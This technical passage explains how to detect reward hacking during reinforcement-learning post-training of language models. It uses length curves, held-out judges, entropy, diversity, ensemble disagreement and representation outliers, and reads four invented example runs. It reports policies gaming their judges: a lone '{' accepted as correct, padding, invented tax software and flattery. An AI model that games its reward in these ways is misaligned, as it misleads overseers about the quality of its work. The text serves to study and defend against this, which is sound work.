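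Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. None reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. A steady length curve is therefore less reassuring in a run with a length correction, because the policy may be exploiting another feature.

### Growth that comes from the loss

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on the answer's score relative to its group. The original version then divides each answer's total loss by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore penalises each token of the short answer ten times as much, so over time the policy's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct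 answers, the same division favours short ones because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length. Its method, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The paper compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics. Answers got longer with both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems.

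PPO runs can have the same bias. Liu and colleagues found the division by answer length in the PPO code of five open-source projects, including TRL.

Logging the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately makes this kind of growth easier to recognise. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early and a later GRPO model on 100 school mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged 212 tokens for both models, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295, a small change in the direction expected from the averaging. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) warns that people often take longer answers as a sign that a model is learning to reason, even though the growth comes disproportionately from wrong answers.

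Researchers disagree about how much the averaging matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO because correct and wrong answers roughly balance within a training step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also affect answer length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied a model learning number puzzles and found that its answers lengthened faster with this division. Training only on the below-average answers reproduced the faster growth, while training only on the above-average ones did not.

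*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes answers that kept getting longer under a loss averaged over tokens rather than answers. This happened even for simple questions that the model already got right at the first attempt. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, answers were nearly twice as long as with a limit of 16,000, but earned little extra reward. *Ring-Zero* attributes the growth to the token-level loss, which it says gives longer answers more credit. But according to Liu and colleagues' derivation, the correct gradient weights every token equally, so the growth may have another cause.

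A developer can test for this source of growth by continuing two copies of a run from the same snapshot, one with the original averaging and one with a constant divisor. If length grows equally fast in both, the division by length isn't the main cause. The constant divisor should keep updates about the same typical size, or the copies will also differ in effective learning rate.

### Longer reasoning that pays off

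If longer reasoning is useful, accuracy on held-out tasks should rise with length. *Recycling Failures* (2026) shows this pattern with a method that reuses partly correct attempts. For most of training, the model trained with this method gave substantially longer answers than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and it was more accurate on three sets of held-out mathematics problems. The extra length may not explain the higher accuracy, since the method also gives the policy better examples to learn from.

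A stricter test is to cut off the policy's reasoning at the length that was typical earlier in training and ask for the final answer. If accuracy hardly drops, the extra tokens contributed little to getting the answer right.

The number of tokens per correct answer shows how much more the policy writes to achieve an improvement in accuracy. If the average answer grows from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens while accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the number of tokens per correct answer rises from 2,000 to 5,000. Over 100 problems, the policy writes 200,000 more tokens to get ten more right, or 20,000 for each additional correct answer. That may be worthwhile for a hard proof but not for a routine question.

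### When answers run into the limit

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal and financial questions, with various AI judges grading the answers against rubrics. Answers at first averaged about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. By the end of training they averaged about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, and between 35% and 96% of them hit the limit before they were finished.

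This happened with every judge. The runs had no effective KL penalty, because the coefficient of 0.1 shown in the logs didn't enter the objective. Plesner and colleagues say their data don't distinguish useful detail from padding or reward hacking. A rubric may reward length indirectly, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, but the questions may also need long answers.

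In one of the financial runs, the share of unfinished answers rose from 9% to 96%. The policy scored 0.38 at the end, compared with 0.45 or 0.46 for policies trained with four of the other judges. The missing conclusions, the judge's grading, or both may have lowered its score.

Average answer length stops being informative near the 5,000-token limit. The limit makes the average level off even if the policy is still changing, and the share of unfinished answers can keep rising after that.

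### Sudden shortening

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about two research ideas and predict which would do better on a benchmark. Most of the reward was for a correct prediction, and a little was for correct formatting. Around step 23,000, answers suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Then answers shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. The model had stopped reasoning and gave only its prediction in the required format.

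Accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the model trained this way got 72.7% of the test pairs right, compared with 71.4% for a version that kept its reasoning. But the researchers wanted explanations as well as predictions. When they penalised answers shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, the model repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. Training the model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning worked better.

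Plesner and colleagues saw a worse collapse in a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions. Its judge agreed with stronger judges on only about half of the rubric points. Average answer length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and the policy ended up scoring lower than the untrained model.

Answers can collapse to a single token without causing a spike in KL. If the starting model stops after one token in one answer out of 1,000, a policy can do so every time at a KL of 6.9 nats.

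Some rewards favour short answers, by design or by accident. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards based on the policy's own certainty. Answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, because shorter answers scored as more certain regardless of the problem's difficulty. With ordinary GRPO, answers stayed near 5,300 tokens.

Length penalties can have a similar effect. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes runs in which length and accuracy fell sharply together after developers added a length penalty. This can happen when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. The shortest wrong answer then gets the highest score, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. The policy therefore learns to end its answers early on hard problems. Penalising length only in correct answers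 removes this incentive.

A policy's answers can become too short or too long on the same task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing with plain GRPO. The paper's method adds a reward for good reasoning steps and a length penalty. Answers grew without limit when only the reasoning reward was added, but their length was stable once the penalty was included too.

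Answer length can also give early warning of a loss in accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained on a single problem where bare final answers earned reward. Its answers got shorter before its accuracy fell on other mathematics problems. This was an extreme case, and shorter answers can also be an improvement, as they were for the technical questions in *A Long Way to Go*. A sudden drop in length is a reason to read some answers and run a held-out test straight away.

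### Splitting a reward gain

Developers can apply the length-band method to any run with saved answers and scores. In this invented example, a developer scores equal numbers of answers from the starting model and the trained policy.

| Length (tokens) | Share of answers, start | Share of answers, trained | Average score, start | Average score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
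| 100–199 | 40% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 200–299 | 10% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The average score rises from 1.60 to 2.59, a gain of 0.99. To find the part that isn't due to length, multiply the gain in each band by the band's average share across the two models:

remainder = 0.30 · 0.2 + 0.40 · 0.3 + 0.30 · 0.1 = 0.21

For the length part, multiply the change in each band's share by the band's average score across the two models:

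length part = −0.40 · 1.10 + 0 · 2.15 + 0.40 · 3.05 = 0.78

The two parts add up to 0.99, so 79% of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. If people don't value the extra length, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a win rate of 55% from the remaining 0.21 points, instead of 73% from the full gain.

Wide bands understate the length part. If answers in the middle band grow from 110 tokens to 190, any reward for that growth counts towards the remainder. Very narrow bands contain too few answers to compare. Since scores for different prompts aren't comparable, it also helps to subtract the starting model's average score for each prompt before sorting the answers into bands.

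The part of the gain explained by length may still reflect real improvement, because longer answers may contain more useful information. The developer can check by showing people pairs of short and long answers that the judge scores very differently. The rest of the gain may not all be real improvement, since it includes any exploit that doesn't depend on length.

### What to log

A few numbers per evaluation are enough to separate most of these cases:

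- The median length and the 10th and 90th percentiles. If half the answers have 200 tokens and half have 5,000, the mean is 2,600, a length that no answer has.
- The share of answers cut off at the token limit, and the share that end normally with an end-of-sequence token. For agents the two may not add up to 100%, because a run can also end at a time limit or a limit on tool calls.
- Average reward within fixed length bands, using the same bands throughout the run.
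- Tokens per correct answer, where a program can check correctness, and the average length of correct and wrong answers separately.
- Length on a fixed set of easy questions that the starting model already answers correctly. Growth there is unlikely to reflect a need for more reasoning.

If the limit on answer length changes during a run, the length curves before and after the change aren't comparable.

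### What length misses

A policy can exploit a judge without changing the length of its answers, for example by replacing a hedged sentence with a confident one or a correction with a compliment. In tests by Fein and colleagues, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when the same answers included an expression of doubt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also tests for biases towards exclamation marks and bold text, which barely affect length.

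Opposite changes in answer length can cancel out in the average. If answers to simple questions grow by 100 tokens and answers to an equal number of hard ones shrink by 100, the mean stays the same while the policy gets worse at both. Length also does not distinguish reasoning from filler, as the repeated sentences in the research-idea experiment show. A measure of repetition would have detected them.

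Training can also fail while answer length looks normal. When Plesner and colleagues used Qwen3 8B as both the policy and its judge, the policy's score on hard medical questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The training logs showed little or slow growth in answer length, and the judge agreed with stronger judges about as often as some judges that produced good policies. The researchers couldn't explain the failure.

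## Other signals to log, and four runs read in full

Several other signals can reveal exploits that leave answer length unchanged. The most direct is a second opinion on the answers.

### A held-out judge

At regular intervals, the developer has the policy answer a fixed set of prompts, and a held-out judge compares these answers with the starting model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins, counting a tie as half a win. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, so Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, once in each order. In their 2025 experiments on four models of seven or eight billion parameters, policies trained with an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty lost much of their win rate late in training.

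Small samples make win rates unreliable. Near 50%, a win rate from 36 comparisons has a margin of error of 16 points, compared with about 4 points for 500 comparisons and 3 for 1,000. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

For mathematics, a program can act as the held-out judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a language model as the only source of reward. Every 10 steps, a program graded 200 of the policy's answers without influencing training. These grades showed when the policy began to exploit flaws in the reward model, such as accepting a lone "{" as a correct answer. The starting model almost never wrote such strings, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to write them occasionally.

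After this fine-tuning, the policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. GRPO's scaling of rewards helps explain the difference. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only accepted answer, so training reinforces it strongly. A developer should therefore plot held-out results for hard and easy prompts separately.

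The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict exploitation. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three hard runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the other accepted it on 13%. A better predictor was how often the starting policy wrote a string, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the flaw the policy exploited first had the highest product.

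A held-out judge can also share the training judge's errors, as GPT-4.1 did when it rewarded invented refusals.

### Which answers people should compare

Human comparisons can settle a disagreement between two judges, but they cost too much to run on every snapshot, so it matters which answers people compare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a judge that agrees with people on typical answers but overrates a few rare ones.

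Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are bad and the judge scores them one point above the good ones. If people label 100 answers from the starting model, there is a 37% chance they see no bad answers. Yet with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives bad answers 99.6% of the time.

Dandapanthula and colleagues instead collect labels on answers from a policy already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on that policy's rarer answers. They tested this on clinical notes and on a task about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Correcting the judge with labels on the starting model's answers left the reward hacking in place, while labels on the answers they selected reduced it.

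This is another reason to show people the answers whose scores have risen most. The developer still needs a random sample to estimate the overall win rate.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across possible next tokens. At each position it equals −Σ p · ln p, and the logged value is the average over positions. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06.

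A sharp fall in entropy can explain why a run has stopped learning. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and later versions whose entropy exploded instead. The book recommends looking first at entropy, the spread of rewards and answer length.

You can't learn much from entropy about whether a policy's answers are good. A policy that always writes "{" and one that always gives the right answer to a multiplication both have almost no entropy. High entropy can come from useful exploration or from nonsense.

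### Repetition and diversity

*Distinct-n*, a common measure of diversity, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a text by the total number. "Very good very good very good" has two different words out of six, so its distinct-1 is 0.33. A falling value can be a sign of loops and padding. It also falls as good answers get longer, because common words recur, so it is better to compare passages of equal length.

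Measuring diversity within each answer misses a policy that gives everyone the same reply. The therapy recommendations that Bai and colleagues saw, for example, could look varied within each answer. Pooling answers to different prompts before computing distinct-n would expose the repetition. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2025) also suggests logging the variance of answer length. If the variance shrinks while the mean stays steady, the policy may be settling on one template.

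These measures can miss even crude exploits. A lone "{" contains no repetition and has a perfect distinct-1 score.

### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble of reward models can be used for monitoring as well as for reward. The developer scores each answer with every model, shifts the scores to a common zero as in the split experiment, and logs their standard deviation. Scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 1.0 have the same mean as scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, but their larger standard deviation suggests that the answer may exploit a quirk of the first model.

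Besides missing errors that the models share, this signal can raise false alarms about good answers of a kind that the comparisons didn't cover.

A version that takes less compute scores the answer several times with a single reward model, using *dropout* to switch off random parts of the model each time. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) used four passes with 10% dropout in the part of the network that produces the score. All four passes share the rest of the network, so they also share its errors. In a statistical model that included other signals, higher uncertainty was associated with slightly less reward hacking at the next checkpoint, whereas a useful warning signal would be associated with more.

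Abahana also compared two held-out judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Their average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 changes between checkpoints. Only one of those 14 disagreements remains if changes smaller than 0.1 on the ten-point scale are ignored. A plot of judge disagreement therefore needs a threshold, or it will mostly show tiny fluctuations.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

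A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, before scoring it. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model with an *information bottleneck*, which compresses this representation to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. Answers that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking tended to lie far from the starting model's answers in the compressed space.

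Their Cluster Separation Index turns this into a number:

1. Group the policy's answers into clusters according to their representations.
2. Measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, it rises to 90 · 0.5 + 10 · 8 = 125. The index also grows with the number of answers, so every measurement should use the same number. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. According to the paper, the index reacts with some delay and requires generating extra answers to test prompts.

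In their 2025 experiments, Miao and colleagues used a different measure, the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much the starting model's answers normally vary in each direction. If those answers have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a move of 0.5 is half a standard deviation along the first axis but five along the second. The method flags an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would lie that far out, assuming a normal distribution. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of answers flagged, so a value near 1% is not a concern.

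Across four models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the policy's other answers. During training on an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In tests with Llama 2 on two datasets, using MOP to decide when to stop training gave higher win rates than using a KL penalty.

GPT-4 checked for only three kinds of hacking: heavy repetition, needless caution and answers that strayed from the question. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the method detects fluent answers that contain false claims. The method also doesn't work with an ordinary reward model, because outliers in that model's representation didn't reliably indicate hacking. A developer can still train a bottleneck model just for monitoring and use it on a run that gets its reward from another source.

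Other detectors need some knowledge of the exploit or a trusted way to label answers. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer a reward function from answers written before and after training, then split it into features. They flag answers that rely on features unusually active in known examples of hacking, so the developer must already have examples of the hack. The method's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hacked answer above a random clean one, was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the proxy reward.

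*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) sorts answers into two groups by their gradients, which describe how training on each answer would change a model. One group consistently had a much higher share of clean answers. The method used GPT-5.3 as a judge to identify that group, but the judge's labels didn't fully match the ground truth.

### When a signal becomes a target

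Subtracting a warning signal from the reward gives the policy an incentive to lower the signal. The policy can do that by behaving better or by finding exploits that the signal misses.

Miao and colleagues tried such a penalty in 2025 by subtracting the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. The penalised runs had very low MOP, but MOP uses the same distance, so this wasn't independent evidence of less hacking. GPT-4's comparisons were a better test. With Llama 2 and the bottleneck reward model, the policy trained with the penalty beat the one trained without it by 39% to 16% on harmlessness prompts, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness prompts, it won by only 28% to 24%.

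Fixing one flaw also leaves the policy with an incentive to find another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one known exploit, and in all four the policy used a different one. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem when developers update the judge during training. The policy and judge adapt to each other and can end up sharing blind spots.

Using a signal only to choose when to stop creates weaker pressure than training on it, because the policy receives no gradient from it, but it still selects for errors in the signal. Suppose 20 snapshots are equally good and a held-out judge makes 200 comparisons for each. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best-looking snapshot will seem 6.6 points better than it is, on average. More comparisons reduce this error but not a consistent bias. If the judge overrates flattery,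 it will keep favouring the most flattering snapshot.

The pressure grows when the developer also uses that judge to choose β, the training data and the learning rate. The developer should use one set of comparisons to make these choices and a separate set, preferably from another judge, to evaluate the final policy.

### Labelling changes between checkpoints

Abahana's June 2026 study combined many of these signals in runs with models about the size of GPT-2. It compared answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints and labelled each change by the direction of the proxy reward and of the main held-out judge's score. A change counted as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose and the judge's score fell. In one case, the model named real tax software at an earlier checkpoint but made up "UberTax" and "LyftTax" at a later one. The proxy reward rose, while the judge's score fell from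 6 to 2.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, 37 of 256 changes, or 14.45%, met this definition:

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Proxy reward fell | 30 | 27 |

In the other 136 changes, at least one score stayed the same. If the two scores had moved up and down independently, each cell would hold about 30 cases, and a count of 37 could easily occur by chance. The judge graded each answer only once, so the 14.45% probably includes many random fluctuations.

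Changes in the checkpoint averages missed reward hacking in 3 of 12 settings. With β = 0.03, for instance, 9.4% of prompt-level changes counted as hacking, but none of the changes in the averages did. Averages can hide real failures on a few prompts, but they also cancel noise, and the study can't fully separate these two effects. Across all settings, 38 of the 64 prompts had at least two hacking changes, about the number expected if the study's 127 hacking changes were scattered over the prompts at random.

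Abahana then tested whether signals from one checkpoint could predict hacking at the next. A model that used earlier scores, KL, uncertainty, length, diversity and repetition had an AUC of 0.821. Hacking was rare, at 6.6% of the test cases, so the model raised many false alarms. The reported figures imply that it flagged about 180 of the 576 cases to catch 30 of the 38 that counted as hacking.

A high earlier judge score was the strongest predictor of hacking, and a low earlier proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Random noise would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high judge score tends to fall at the next measurement and an unusually low proxy reward tends to rise. Together, those two changes meet the definition of hacking.

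The test also split the changes at random, so the same prompts and runs appeared in both training and test data. The AUC may be lower on new prompts and runs. The study had no human grades and didn't repeat its runs with different random seeds. Because it used small models, it provides little evidence about how often large ones hack.

The prompt-level comparison still helps a developer choose what to inspect. If the proxy score rises for a prompt while the held-out score falls, the developer can have the judge grade both answers several more times. If the fall persists, it is worth having a person check it.

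### Four runs

These four runs are invented. In A, B and C, the score comes from a learned reward model and is shown as the gain over the starting model. A separate judge compares each run's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts. In D, the score is the share of training problems for which the model's answer passes a program's check, and the held-out result comes from 1,000 new problems with separate checks. KL is the total per answer, measured from the starting model.

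| Run | Score | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 2.4, 2.6 | 5, 11, 12 | 210, 225, 228 | 55%, 63%, 64% wins |
| B | 1.0, 2.4, 4.0 | 5, 18, 60 | 210, 340, 690 | 55%, 60%, 47% wins |
| C | 1.0, 2.4, 3.3 | 5, 11, 12 | 210, 222, 226 | 55%, 58%, 49% wins |
| D | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 5, 30, 70 | 800, 1,500, 1,900 | 28%, 45%, 62% correct |

At the first checkpoint of runs A, B and C, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 73% win rate, but the held-out judge gives 55%. The scores overstate progress from the start, so the direction of the held-out result is more informative than the size of the score.

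In run A, the score and KL have almost stopped rising, which doesn't show whether quality has peaked. Length is stable, with no sign of padding. The win rate moved from 63% to 64%, well within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that the answers have become worse. The developer can keep the last snapshot and continue training a copy with β halved. If the win rate rises with the score, the penalty was limiting useful learning. If only the score rises, the original snapshot is the better choice.

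Run B has the highest score of the three. Between the last two checkpoints, its score grew by a factor of 1.67 and the square root of its KL by 1.83, which is close to the usual relation, so the growing KL isn't suspicious in itself. Longer answers account for part of the drift. Total KL more than tripled, but the answers doubled in length, so KL per token rose only from 0.053 to 0.087 nats. Meanwhile, the win rate fell from 60% to 47%.

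The developer should stop run B and test the snapshots saved between the last two checkpoints, because quality may have peaked there. Comparing scores among answers of similar length would show how much of the gain came from longer answers. If length explains most of it, the developer should retrain the reward model with new comparisons that include long, poor answers, then resume training from the best snapshot. A stronger KL penalty alone would slow the run without correcting the reward model.

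Run C looks better than A on score and KL alone, with a higher score at the same distance from the starting model. But its score rose 0.9 points over the last nat of KL, after rising an average of 0.23 per nat over the previous six. A new skill could cause such a jump, but so could an exploit that replaced other changes without adding much KL. Length is almost the same in both runs. Only the held-out result clearly separates them, falling from 58% to 49%.

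The developer should pause run C and have people compare answers from the last two snapshots, both on a random sample of prompts and on the prompts where the score rose most. If people prefer the earlier answers, the developer should return to the second snapshot and repair the judge. If they prefer the later ones, the held-out judge is wrong and the run can continue. Checking for representation outliers or disagreement among reward models could help find suspicious answers, but a clean result on either check wouldn't outweigh the human comparison.

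Run D would set off a fixed KL alarm at its second checkpoint, although its accuracy on new problems more than doubled over the run. Its answers also became much longer. At the last checkpoint its KL per token is 0.037 nats, less than run A's 0.053. If its answers to the new problems are as long on average as the logged ones, the policy writes about 2,860, 3,330 and 3,060 tokens per correct answer at the three checkpoints, so from the first checkpoint to the last, length grew roughly in proportion to accuracy.

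The gap between training and held-out accuracy has grown from 2 points to 8, so the policy may be learning some quirks of the training problems or their checks. Run D should continue, with regular tests of older skills and closer checks of answers that pass the training check. If the task is programming, hidden tests can help check those answers. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by programming agents, found no outright hack that passed every held-out test on clearly specified problems. But honest solutions can also fail held-out tests, and some agents hacked without passing even the visible ones. So the developer should read a sample of the failures and some of the passes before deciding that the checks are sound.
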